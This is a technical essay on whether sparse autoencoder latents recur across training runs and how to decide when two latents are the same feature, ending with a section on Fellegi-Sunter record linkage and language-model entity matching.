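
Two runs can cover the same region of activation space with different directions. For example, one run might place three directions in a plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, while another places three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each set can reconstruct any point in the plane using at most two active latents. But each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the other set, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no pair passes a matching threshold of 0.7 even though both runs recovered the same subspace.

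Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in GPT-2, whose activations have 768 dimensions. They measured effective rank, which is how many dimensions a set of directions effectively uses. It was about 450 to 500 for the unstable directions of a run and about 620 for equally large sets of stable directions. The main dimensions of the unstable directions in one run also approximated the unstable directions in other runs well.

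Agreement between runs is most informative when it involves only a few main dimensions of the full space, because a larger subspace contains more of a random direction by chance. For example, a subspace with 60% of the dimensions contains on average 60% of a random direction's squared length.

To check that such a mechanism could produce unstable latents, the researchers built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time. The 20 had a reappearance probability of about 0.25, although they were as real as the others. A latent's failure to return is therefore weak evidence against the underlying feature, but it makes that latent a doubtful entry in an inventory. It might be better to record the shared subspace instead. Gerasimov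 and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not establish that all unstable latents in real models arise this way.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict recurrence from a single run, which would avoid the need to train many SAEs. They trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M, a smaller model in the same family, and labeled a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither. The best single predictor was crowding, a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary.

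Latents in crowded regions returned more often than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, on the theory that every run would be forced to find isolated directions. Given one stable and one unstable latent, crowding ranked the stable one higher 82% of the time, while frequency of activity did so 61% of the time. Combining six such statistics raised the rate to 87%. These rates exclude latents that returned in only one of the other runs, which are presumably harder to classify.

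Lim and colleagues found little sign that crowded latents passed the test by matching a neighbour of their true counterpart. Matched latents were mostly active on the same tokens, while the second-best matches were not. Deduplication therefore risks merging the latents most likely to return, because a rule that merges similar directions makes most of its merges in the crowded regions where those latents are found.

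### A dictionary pooled from many runs

Combining several runs may recover latents that a single run misses. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many GPT-2 dictionaries and removed repeats greedily, going through the latents one by one and keeping each only if its similarity to every latent already kept was below 0.7.

The result of a greedy rule depends on the order in which it considers directions. For example, suppose directions A, B and C lie in a plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. A and B have a similarity of 0.77, as do B and C, but A and C have a similarity of only 0.17. The rule keeps A and C if it starts with A, but keeps only B if it starts with B.

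The researchers then estimated how often each remaining latent reappeared among the source dictionaries, and built new SAEs of the usual size, 16,384 latents. One used the latents most likely to reappear, one used the least likely, and one used a random selection. After brief further training on about two million tokens, the SAE with the most likely latents reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. The SAE with the least likely latents did worse than one that started from random weights and had the same brief training. The method required only a modest number of source dictionaries.

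On standard benchmarks, the dictionary of latents that often returned was slightly better than an ordinary one at concentrating a known concept in a single latent (0.673 against 0.656) and had better automatic descriptions (0.850 against 0.818). It was slightly worse on two tests that remove a concept by switching off latents (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107).

This is the most direct evidence that merging across runs can yield a usable dictionary. The procedure requires training several SAEs, and some of the gain in stability was lost during the further training, when some latents drifted towards directions that returned less often, probably because those directions help reconstruction. The procedure also selects only for recurrence, so it would keep an absorbed latent that returns every time.

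### Training for consistency

Another approach is to change the training so that separate runs agree in the first place. An ordinary encoder has to estimate all the activities in one step. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suspected that errors in these estimates push the decoder directions apart in different runs. Their method has no encoder. For each activation x, it searches for the non-negative activities a₁ to aₘ that minimize

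½‖x − (c + a₁d₁ + … + aₘdₘ)‖² + λ(a₁ + … + aₘ)

with the decoder directions held fixed. This search is known as sparse coding. The penalty makes the activities too small, so a second step adjusts the strengths of the active latents without it. Only then does the method update the directions, and the cycle begins again with the next batch of data.

Sparse coding alone produced thousands of near-copies, so Choi and colleagues penalized latents that have similar directions and are active together. For each active latent, the method finds the most similar other latent active on the same input. If their similarity s exceeds a margin μ, the method adds a penalty to the loss, in the simplest form (s − μ)².

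The experiments compared the method with six SAE designs on two vision models and two language models, using three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. After one-to-one matching, the decoder directions from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.84, compared with 0.82 for the best competing design and a mean of 0.71 for all six. The activities of matched latents had an average correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the best competitor and a mean of 0.57. The method's advantage over the best competitor is therefore small for directions and larger for activities.

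The most useful result for deduplication came when Choi and colleagues removed the penalty on similar directions. On CLIP, a vision model, this raised the consistency of directions from 0.78 to 0.85, but it also raised the number of duplicates among the 12,288 latents from one to 5,564, averaged across several similarity thresholds. When they removed duplicates at a threshold of 0.6, which eliminated 41% of the latents, consistency fell back to 0.78. On Pythia-160M, removing duplicates at the same threshold eliminated 29% of the latents and lowered consistency from 0.84 to 0.79, below the 0.81 of the full method.

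Duplicate latents can raise the average similarity between runs, as a toy example shows. If two runs both find direction A exactly, but the first run's B and the second run's B′ have a similarity of only 0.2, the average is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. If each run also contains two more copies of A, the average rises to (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2)/4 = 0.8, even though the runs have no more distinct directions in common.

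| First run | Second run | One-to-one score | Nearest-neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, B′ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A, A, A, B | A, A, A, B′ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A, A, A, B | A, B′, C′, D′ | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In the last row, only the first run has copies, and C′ and D′ are perpendicular to everything in the first run. Nearest-neighbour matching from the first run still gives 0.8, because all three copies can match the same latent. One-to-one matching gives 0.3, because two of the copies must be matched to latents that do not resemble them. One-to-one matching therefore keeps copies in one dictionary from inflating the score, but not copies in both. A consistency score is more informative if it is reported with a count of duplicates or computed after removing them.

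Even when repeated training returns the same latents, it is unclear how finely a dictionary should divide concepts. In one of the smaller CLIP dictionaries, a single latent responded to golden retrievers, while a larger dictionary had six related latents for details such as fur, tails and muzzles. The new method split concepts in this way more than the original SAE design did. For the largest Pythia-160M dictionaries, it also took about ten times as long to train as a TopK SAE. Choi and colleagues tested it only on small models.

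Penalizing large weights takes less compute. Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Among latents that had not collapsed during training, the share that passed the strict encoder and decoder test rose from under 2% to about 35%. But most latents did collapse, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in the dictionaries they examined most closely. Multiplying the shares by these counts gives roughly 600 shared latents with the penalty and at most about 330 without it, so the number of shared latents grew much less than the share did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty helps mainly by making the dictionary smaller, but they did not compare their SAEs with ordinary ones of that size.

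### What identifiability theory adds

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines an SAE as identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data yield nearly the same directions and nearly the same activities, ignoring differences in the order or sign of the latents. The definition concerns agreement between runs and requires no list of true features.

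They prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can use the same directions, reconstruct the data equally well, and still activate different latents on the same input. Suppose a dictionary contains "blue", "square" and "blue square", as in the earlier example. One encoder may activate the first two latents and another only the third, with the same reconstruction. Two such runs would give a user different explanations even though their dictionaries are identical.

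Nelson and colleagues also prove a positive result. Two SAEs must nearly agree, in directions and in activities, under these assumptions:

- Both reconstruct almost every activation with little error.
- The directions active on any two inputs, taken together, are close to perpendicular.
- Latents occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together.
- The strengths of the active latents vary enough from one input to another.

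As the reconstruction error approaches zero, so does the disagreement.

The second assumption applies to pairs of inputs, so it rules out duplicates, even copies of a direction that are active in different contexts. The third is hard to reconcile with hierarchies. If "short" is active only where "starts with S" is also active, the formal version of the assumption fails, because any two inputs that activate "short" also activate "starts with S". Real SAEs also leave substantial reconstruction error, so the theorem is better read as a list of what can go wrong than as a guarantee about existing dictionaries.

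Experiments support this. On artificial data with random directions, three changes to the TopK design together raised the similarity of matched directions from 0.61 to nearly 1. The changes were allowing negative activities, penalizing active directions that are far from perpendicular, and giving the encoder several steps. On Pythia-160M, the same combination scored 0.80, slightly below the ordinary TopK SAE's 0.81. Allowing negative activities alone scored highest there, at 0.87.

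### Whether more data helps

Training on more tokens can make more latents recur across runs. In the main setting of Lim and colleagues, 15% of the latents they could label were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. With 256 active latents per token instead of 64, however, almost none became stable even after a billion tokens.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens with SAEs trained on fewer. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents passed the strict encoder and decoder test with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with 5 million tokens, so an SAE can reconstruct well even when more training data would still change its latents.

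These figures compare SAEs trained on different amounts of data, not SAEs trained on the same amount with different seeds. The runs may even have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were unrelated.

Their theorem gives four conditions under which an SAE trained on a fraction of the data will eventually find the same latents as one trained on all of it. Both must minimize the same loss on the same kind of data, the samples must be large enough to represent that data, training must come close to the best possible solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same latents. More data directly helps only with the second. If several dictionaries are equally good, or if training runs end at different suboptimal solutions,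 disagreement can persist however much text is used. In the longest test, Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for their GPT-2 dictionaries from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell, then levelled off at about 8%.

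## When do two latents count as the same feature?

Most comparisons between training runs count two latents as the same if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. But a latent also has a pattern of activity, an effect on the model's output and usually a written description, and two latents can match on one of these but differ on another. The right test depends on the use. Tagging documents with latents requires knowing when each latent is active, while editing a model by switching off a latent requires knowing how that changes the output.

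### Measuring direction, activity and effect

Suvorikova and colleagues define three of these comparisons as cosines. Decoder similarity is the simplest. If both directions have length 1, it is their dot product:

decoder similarity = d₁ · d₂

Comparing directions requires no text, so it takes little compute even for large dictionaries. It only makes sense when both dictionaries describe the same location in the same model, because directions from different spaces have no common coordinates.

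Co-activation compares when two latents are active, and how strongly:

co-activation = mean(f₁f₂) / √(mean(f₁²) × mean(f₂²))

f₁ and f₂ are the activities of the two latents on a token, and the means are taken over a sample of text. The result is 0 if the latents are never active together and 1 if their activities are always proportional. Suppose one latent is active on 100 tokens, another is active on only 25 of those tokens, and all nonzero activities equal 1. Their co-activation is 25/√(100 × 25) = 0.5, even though the narrower latent is never active without the broader one.

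Activity can also link latents from different models if the models divide text into the same tokens. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired latents of Pythia-70M with latents of Pythia-160M by their correlation on about 30,000 tokens. Many pairs joined latents that were most active on punctuation, spaces or padding, and some latents were the best match for several others. The researchers filtered out both kinds of pair before comparing the whole dictionaries.

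Effect similarity compares what happens when a researcher removes each latent's contribution from the activation x. If F stands for the rest of the model's computation, from x to the output, the effect of removing latent 1 is

e₁(x) = F(x − f₁(x)d₁) − F(x)

and the similarity of two effects is

effect similarity = mean(e₁ · e₂) / √(mean(‖e₁‖²) × mean(‖e₂‖²))

It ranges from −1, for opposite effects, to 1. It takes the most compute of the three, because the later layers have to run again for every latent.

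### How far the measures can disagree

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and co-activation place no limits on each other, even in SAEs that reconstruct every activation exactly. If activations all lie along one direction and differ only in strength, one latent could be active for strengths up to 2 and another for strengths above 2. Both latents add the same direction, so their decoder similarity is 1, but they are never active together, so their co-activation is 0. If activations instead always contain two perpendicular directions in equal amounts, a latent for each direction gives a decoder similarity of 0 and a co-activation of 1.

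Effect similarity has a simple relation to the other two when the later computation is linear, meaning that it multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix J and perhaps adds a constant:

effect similarity = co-activation × cos(Jd₁, Jd₂)

The second factor is the cosine similarity between the two decoder directions after the later computation has transformed them. It equals the ordinary decoder similarity if J preserves angles, but in general it can be quite different. Since a cosine is at most 1, effect similarity can never exceed co-activation in the linear case.

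A small example shows how much J can matter. Suppose two latents have decoder directions u + v and u − v, where v is perpendicular to u and a tenth as long. Their decoder similarity is 0.98, but if the later computation responds only to v, removing one latent has exactly the opposite effect to removing the other.

| Pair of latents, with a linear later computation | Decoder similarity | Co-activation | Effect similarity |
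|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, never active together | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Perpendicular directions, activities always proportional | 0 | 1 | Anything from −1 to 1 |
| Nearly parallel directions whose common part has no effect, activities always proportional | 0.98 | 1 | −1 |

Language models are nonlinear, but the formula is a good approximation when removing a latent changes the activation only slightly. Suvorikova and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error, which depends on the curvature of the later computation.

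The first row of the table resembles the sharded pair that Zhang and Wang studied, one latent for "the" and one for possessives. Those latents were active on 316 and 57 tokens, with 7 in common. If all activations were equally strong, this overlap would give a co-activation of about 0.05, and their effect similarity could hardly exceed that. Yet the two directions had similar effects when added where neither latent was active. Whether the two latents have the same effect therefore depends on whether we remove them where they occur or add them elsewhere. Effect similarity suits the case of removal, while the decoder directions that Zhang and Wang prefer suit the case of addition.

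Latents in trained dictionaries can also activate together despite having different decoder directions. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs with different seeds on TinyStories-1M, a tiny model that writes children's stories. About 30% of latents had a partner in another run with a co-activation of at least 0.7, but only 1.1% had one with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. Comparing directions alone would therefore have missed most of the latents whose activity recurred in another run. Each dictionary had only 64 latents, so the gap may be smaller in other dictionaries.

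A latent's decoder direction can also match even though the latent is almost useless. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that when an SAE keeps only the k largest outputs, a latent may learn the correct decoder direction but rarely be active, because other latents nearly always have larger outputs. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) identifies a latent by its encoder and decoder together, instead of by its decoder direction alone.

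### Agreement between descriptions

Of the four kinds of evidence, most users see only the written descriptions. These usually summarize the texts on which a latent is most active, so they may leave out the latent's effect.

Latents with similar decoder directions tend to have similar descriptions. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) matched the latents of two Pythia-160M dictionaries one to one and had a language model rate the similarity of each pair's descriptions from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.71 for pairs with a decoder similarity of about 0.1, 4.12 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58, and 8.28 for pairs above 0.58. Each average covers only 20 pairs.

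The reverse inference, from similar descriptions to similar latents, is much weaker. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 latents of Llama 3.1 8B and selected the 10% of pairs with the lowest decoder similarity. With the default labels from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of latents, 15.92% of these pairs were among the 10% with the most similar descriptions. The share would be 10% if descriptions were unrelated to directions, so these labels did worse than chance. Part of the excess may be real, because the least similar directions can point partly opposite ways, and opposites often concern the same topic. But the share fell to 6.66% with labels by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and to 3.74% with labels by a model that He and colleagues trained for the task, which indicates that much of the apparent similarity came from vague wording.

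In one of their examples, the default labels for two distant latents were "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". The trained model described one as HTML and CSS elements and the other as code that fills and migrates databases. A deduplication rule that relied on the default labels might well have merged the two latents.

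*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tested five latents from one SAE whose descriptions all mentioned coffee or cafes. The test used ten terms per latent that should activate it if its description was right, such as "Coffeehouse playlist" for a latent about cafe culture, and measured all five latents on all the terms. The latent described as "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was barely active on any of them. Shared descriptions are useful for finding candidate pairs, but deciding whether two latents are the same feature also requires measurement.

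### A match by degrees

Applying a threshold to any of these measures gives a yes-or-no answer, which doesn't fit split or absorbed latents. Suvorikova and colleagues instead calculate how much of one latent corresponds to each latent in another dictionary. They use optimal transport, a method for finding the most efficient way to move quantities from one set of places to another. Other researchers have also used it to match latents across layers.

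Each latent starts with a mass equal to its energy, the average of its squared activity, as a share of the total for its dictionary. A transport plan P states how much mass Pⱼₖ goes from latent j in one dictionary to latent k in the other. All the mass of j has to go somewhere, and k must receive exactly its own share. Moving mass between two latents costs 2(1 − co-activation) per unit, so it is free between latents with proportional activity and most expensive between latents that are never active together. The best plan minimizes

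sum of Pⱼₖ × 2(1 − co-activationⱼₖ) + ε × (a penalty on concentrated plans)

The penalty makes the plan smoother and quicker to compute, and ε sets how much it counts.

Two of the TinyStories-1M dictionaries each had a latent that was most active on words such as "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the plan moved 98.75% of one latent's mass to the other. That mass filled only 54.76% of the receiving latent, which had about 1.8 times as much energy. The smaller latent therefore corresponds almost entirely to the larger one, while nearly half of the larger one corresponds to something else. A one-to-one matching might record this asymmetric overlap as a single match. The percentages measure only energy and co-activation, so they do not prove that the latents have the same meaning or effect.

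Suppose the base64 latent has 50% of its energy on letters, 30% on digits and 20% on other characters. In an idealized split, another dictionary has one latent for each kind of character, all with the original direction. The plan then sends 50%, 30% and 20% of the broad latent's mass to these three narrow latents. Their co-activations with the broad latent are the square roots of these shares, about 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45, so a threshold of 0.7 would find only the letter latent.

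For absorption, suppose one dictionary has clean latents for "starts with S" and "short", and 20% of the energy of "starts with S" falls on the word "short". In the other dictionary, the general latent does not fire on that word, and the "short" latent adds both directions. If the activities of the two clean latents are proportional wherever they overlap, and ε is close to zero, the plan sends 80% of the clean general latent to the other general latent and 20% to the absorbing "short" latent, which also receives all of the clean "short" latent. The two "short" latents have a co-activation of 1, so they would look identical if compared by activity alone. The 20% that comes from "starts with S" shows that one of them has absorbed part of a more general feature.

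These results hold when the plan includes only the latents involved. In a full dictionary, all the latents share the same mass, and the smoothing can move some of it to latents that don't match. Suvorikova and colleagues checked this by comparing dictionaries with themselves, where an ideal plan would leave each latent's mass in place. With ε at 0.10, almost all the mass stayed in place in TinyStories-1M and 73% to 81% did in GPT-2 small and the larger TinyStories-33M, but only 28% to 29% did in Pythia-160M. A low percentage for a Pythia latent may therefore reflect the smoothing more than any difference between dictionaries.

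The energy weights give a few very active latents much of the mass. In the larger dictionaries (3,072 or 6,144 latents), between 2 and 16 latents, often active on punctuation and function words, held about half of the energy but accounted for only 16% to 29% of the transport cost. The latents with the least energy, which together held about a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40% of the cost. Disagreement among low-energy latents therefore contributes much more to a dictionary's total cost than their share of the energy would suggest.

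### The choice of text changes the answer

Decoder similarity does not depend on the input text, but co-activation, effects and transport plans do, because two latents may be active together on one topic and separately on another.

Suvorikova and colleagues compared the same five TinyStories-1M dictionaries on 768 stories about animals and 768 about families. The average transport cost was 1.028 on animals and 1.054 on families, a difference of about 2.6%. The cost was higher on families for all ten pairs of dictionaries. They estimated that 64% of the difference arose because the latents' energy shifted between topics, and 36% because their co-activations changed.

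With ten seeds per model, this topic effect was too small to distinguish from zero in the larger models, GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M. But individual matches still changed with the topic. In each setting, the researchers ran 120 tests of whether the fraction of mass that moved between chosen latents was the same for both topics. They found a difference in 91 of the tests for TinyStories-1M and in 55 to 73 for each of the larger settings. A pair of latents can thus pass a co-activation threshold on one body of text and fail it on another, even when the dictionaries overall appear equally similar on both.

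Comparisons between latents can go wrong when the sampled text leaves out rare documents. In one simulation, a kind of document that strongly affected the comparison made up 0.5% of the data, and 145 of 200 samples of 64 documents each contained none. The confidence intervals from all 145 samples were wrong, and a researcher could not have detected this from the samples themselves. Anyone who merges latents by their activity should therefore record which text they used and check that it contains enough examples of what the rarer latents respond to.

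### Removing a latent and its match

The most direct test for someone who wants to edit a model is to remove each latent and compare the results. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did this for two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The main experiment covered three settings, each with five SAEs that differed only in their seed. Li sampled 128 latents from each SAE and paired each with a latent in each of the other four, using one-to-one matching on decoder directions, for a total of 2,560 pairs per setting.

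For each pair, Li subtracted one latent's contribution from the activations, ran the later layers and recorded the change in the output, e₁. Li then did the same with the matched latent to obtain e₂. The output error is

output error = sum of ‖e₂ − e₁‖² / sum of ‖e₁‖²

over 500 images that had no part in training the SAEs. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, so the difference between the two changes may be at most half as large as the original change. Unlike effect similarity, this measure also takes size into account. A matched latent whose removal changes the output in the right direction but by half the right amount just passes.

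Li first checked the test on altered copies of the SAEs. In one kind of copy, Li reordered and rescaled the latents without changing what they contributed, and all 640 pairs passed. In the other kind, Li kept every decoder direction but gave each latent another latent's encoder. These pairs had a decoder similarity of exactly 1, but none of the 640 passed.

Three controls measured how often unrelated latents would pass. None of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed when the partner came from an SAE whose decoder directions had stayed at their random starting values. When the partner came from an SAE trained on random numbers with the same covariance as the activations, one of 2,560 pairs passed for DINOv2 at layer 11 and none for SigLIP. Li did not train such SAEs for layer 6. Shuffling the matches among trained latents produced no passes in 4,608 pairs. Genuine matches passed far more often,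 although the share that passed varied widely.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents per dictionary | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Average active latents per vector | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Matched pairs that passed, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Pairs with encoder and decoder similarity above 0.7 | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Share of those pairs that passed | 59% | 79% | 89% |

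Every pair that passed had both an encoder and a decoder similarity above 0.7, so in these settings the strict test that Paulo and Belrose used for language models would have kept all of them, along with some pairs that failed. The pass rate depends less on the choice of 0.25 as the bound than on the setting. For DINOv2 at layer 6, 7.5% of pairs would pass with a bound of 0.1 and 16.3% with a bound of 0.5.

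The experiment does not explain why the settings differ so much. Layer 6 had the most active latents per vector and the fewest close matches, but its edits also passed through more of the later layers. Li also could not check whether latents that pass keep their meaning. Li tried to name latents after the objects marked in the images, but at most 65 of the 640 sampled latents in any setting had at least half of their activity on one kind of object.

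### Predicting the result without running the later layers

Li also tested two ways to predict, with less computation, whether a pair would pass. The cosine rule predicts a pass if the decoder similarity is at least 0.96 and the encoder similarity is at least 0.71. Li had fitted these thresholds on a fourth setting. The rule was wrong for 57, 66 and 86 of the 2,560 pairs in the three settings, in the order of the table, mostly because it predicted failure for pairs that passed.

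The layer rule compares what the two latents add to the activations at the layer where the SAE sits. It uses the same ratio as the output error but skips the later layers. Because decoder directions have length 1, the ratio simplifies to

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the decoder similarity, ρ is the co-activation and r is the overall strength of the matched latent's activity divided by that of the original. The rule predicts a pass if the result is at most 0.25.

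If two latents of equal strength (r = 1) have a decoder similarity of 0.95 and a co-activation of 0.6, the layer error is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.86, so they clearly fail even though their directions are close. If their co-activation is 0.95 instead, the error is 0.195 and the rule predicts a pass.

The formula also implies that the usual matching threshold, a decoder similarity of 0.7, is too loose to ensure that one latent could replace the other, though it may find related latents. For given c and ρ, the error is lowest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². For this to be 0.25 or less, cρ must be at least about 0.87, which a pair with a decoder similarity of 0.7 can't reach however well the activities agree.

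The layer rule was wrong for 34, 23 and 34 pairs. Li added this rule after seeing the main results, so this first comparison could have favoured it. But it also made fewer errors than the cosine rule on new images and on a new sample of latents, where the layer rule was wrong for 33, 32 and 38 pairs and the cosine rule for 58, 63 and 63.

A match might fail because the other dictionary splits the latent into several, so Li also tried replacing a latent with a group. One method added up to eight latents from the other dictionary one at a time, each at its natural strength, and raised the number of passes by zero, one and five. The other fitted a weighted sum of all the latents in the other dictionary and raised it by 41, 47 and 62. Among pairs without both similarities above 0.7, the weighted sum turned at most 11 failures into passes in any setting. Simple splitting therefore explains few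 of the failures. The groups could still fail when two runs cover the same subspace with different directions, because the right mixture would then vary by input and these replacements use fixed weights.

The layer rule is much faster than the full test. For DINOv2 at layer 6, it added 0.01 seconds per pair, while running the later layers took about 1.08 seconds. Li suggests using the layer rule to screen pairs and keeping the full test for edits whose effect on the output matters. Running the full test only where the two rules disagreed would cover 37 to 68 of the 2,560 pairs and leave 13 to 27 wrong predictions.

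At least one of the layer rule's errors was not due to chance. A pair in DINOv2 at layer 11 had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451, and the disagreement persisted on 250 images that Li had not used before. The two latents added similar vectors at the layer, but later computation enlarged the difference between them. Wrongly rejecting a good pair leaves a duplicate entry in an inventory, but wrongly accepting a pair like this one is worse because it leads users to believe that two edits are interchangeable when they are not.

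## How does entity resolution decide that two records match?

Entity resolution weights each agreement between two records by how much more often it occurs between records of the same person than between records of different people, then adds up the weights. The surname may agree while the date of birth differs, and either may contain a typing error. Li's layer rule combines direction, activity and strength by a formula that follows from how an SAE adds vectors, but no such formula exists for people's records.

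Winkler, a statistician at the US Census Bureau, credits the geneticist Howard Newcombe with introducing the idea around 1959. Fellegi and Sunter worked out the mathematics in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), and much software still uses their model.

### The weight of an agreement

The model needs two probabilities for each comparison, such as "same date of birth":

- m is the probability of that result if the two records belong to the same person.
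- u is the probability of that result if they belong to different people.

m mostly reflects the quality of the data, and u reflects coincidence. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to a widely used linkage program, suggests that two records of one person might agree on date of birth 98% of the time. If birth dates are spread evenly over 30 years, two different people agree about once in 10,000 pairs. The ratio m/u is then about 9,800, so the agreement makes the odds of a match 9,800 times higher. Agreement on sex only about doubles the odds, because half of all random pairs agree. A disagreement has a ratio too. For date of birth it is about 0.02/0.9999, which makes the odds 50 times lower.

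If the comparisons are independent, their ratios multiply, so their logarithms add:

match weight = log₂(λ/(1 − λ)) + log₂(m₁/u₁) + log₂(m₂/u₂) + …

Here λ is the share of all pairs that match. A match weight of M corresponds to a probability of 2^M/(1 + 2^M), so a weight of 0 means even odds. In an example from the Splink guide, a pair starts at −6.67 because few pairs match. Forename adds 4.74, surname 6.49 and email 8.00, while date of birth subtracts 1.97 and city 1.12. The total is about 9.5, which corresponds to a match probability of 0.999.

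Fellegi and Sunter also let the weight depend on which value the records share. If a fraction p of people have a certain surname, two records of the same person both show it with probability about p, and records of two different people both show it with probability p². The ratio is 1/p, so sharing a surname multiplies the odds of a match by 10,000 if one person in 10,000 has it, but only by 100 if 1% of people do. A missing surname gets a weight of zero because it isn't evidence for or against a match.

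### Two thresholds and a band between them

Every pair of records produces a pattern of agreements and disagreements. Fellegi and Sunter rank the possible patterns from highest to lowest m/u. Starting from the top, they label patterns as links until the u values add up to the highest false-link rate the user will accept. Starting from the bottom, they label patterns as non-links until the m values add up to the highest acceptable rate of missed matches. The patterns in between are "possible links", which people have to check by hand.

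They proved that no other rule with the same two error rates leaves fewer pairs undecided. A user who accepts higher error rates can reduce the number of undecided pairs, eventually to zero.

Some systems use two thresholds and others use one. STC's *IWeb Administrator Guide* describes a system, used by Arizona's health department, that has two thresholds and sends the pairs between them to an administrator. The British justice ministry links people's records across prisons, probation and courts with a single threshold on the match probability, according to its *Splink Master Record*.

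### Estimating the weights without known matches

Users rarely have a large set of pairs whose true status they know. Fellegi and Sunter showed that three comparisons are enough to estimate m and u without such a set, provided that the comparisons are independent among matches and also among non-matches. The analyst counts how many pairs agree on each comparison, on each combination of two, and on all three. These seven counts give seven equations with seven unknowns: three values of m, three values of u, and the number of matches.

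The method relies on how often fields agree together. If the two records in every pair came from different people, agreement on surname would be unrelated to agreement on date of birth. When more pairs agree on both than chance would produce, the method attributes the excess to matches. Fellegi and Sunter warned that the estimates can be far off if the files are small or the comparisons are not independent.

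Newer programs often use expectation maximization, which Mismo's *Fellegi-Sunter Model* lists as the option for unlabelled data. This method starts with guessed values of m and u, calculates each pair's match probability, re-estimates m and u from those probabilities, and repeats until the values barely change.

### Blocking, and what a missed block costs

Comparing every record in one file of 100,000 with every record in another of the same size takes ten billion comparisons. To reduce this number, Fellegi and Sunter compared only records whose surnames have the same Soundex code, which groups names by how they sound. They treated all other pairs as non-links without comparing them.

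Blocking lowers the false-link rate because some pairs that would have been wrongly linked are never compared. It raises the rate of missed matches by the total m of all the skipped patterns that would otherwise have been links or possible links, and no later step can recover these matches.

A strict block fails when the blocking field contains an error. In *EnsembleLink*, Dasanaike (2026) gives the example of "Los Angeles, Califronia", which has no candidate matches if the program compares only records from the same state. When Dasanaike linked political candidates to voter records, restricting the search to one surname lowered accuracy from 0.990 to 0.960, even though the block tolerated misspellings. But a block helps when the field is reliable and the rest of the record is ambiguous. Restricting the search to one country raised accuracy from 0.843 to 0.926 for political parties, many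 of which have namesakes abroad.

Nearest-neighbour search can find candidate pairs without requiring records to agree exactly on any field. *BlockingPy* (Strojny and Beręsewicz, 2025) joins all the fields of a record into one string, represents the string by its short letter sequences, and looks for the most similar strings. In the paper's test on two files of fictitious people, this reduced the number of pairs to compare from about 624 million to about 25,000. The remaining pairs included 997 of the 1,000 true matches checked.

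### Matching by language models

A language model can replace the table of weights by classifying a pair of records as a match or not. It may match "OKC" to Oklahoma City, which a comparison of letters would miss. On four tasks that mostly involved matching names, Dasanaike's combination of retrieval and a small language model was right in 84% to 99% of cases, compared with 10% to 71% for fastLink, a Fellegi-Sunter program. The tasks were probably hard for fastLink because names alone provide few separate comparisons to add up.

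The gap is smaller on richer records. Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) released 755,540 pairs from sanctions lists and similar registers in *OpenSanctions Pairs*. The existing matcher, which weights 18 comparisons much as Fellegi and Sunter do, had an F1 score of 91.3%, and the best language model, GPT-4o, reached 99.0%. These scores look higher than they should, for three reasons. Answering "match" for every pair gives an F1 score of 87.0%. A third of the pairs are matches that followed automatically from other matches. Every pair had also passed blocking, so the test doesn't count matches that blocking missed.

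The older matcher and the language models also make different kinds of errors. The older matcher found 99.4% of the matches, but 16% of the pairs it linked were not matches. It gave a score of 0.98 to two men named Khalid Mehmood on a Pakistani list, though they had different fathers and identity numbers. Smith and colleagues told the language models to look for contradictions instead of similarities. Claude Opus 4.5 then made few false links but missed 8% of the matches.

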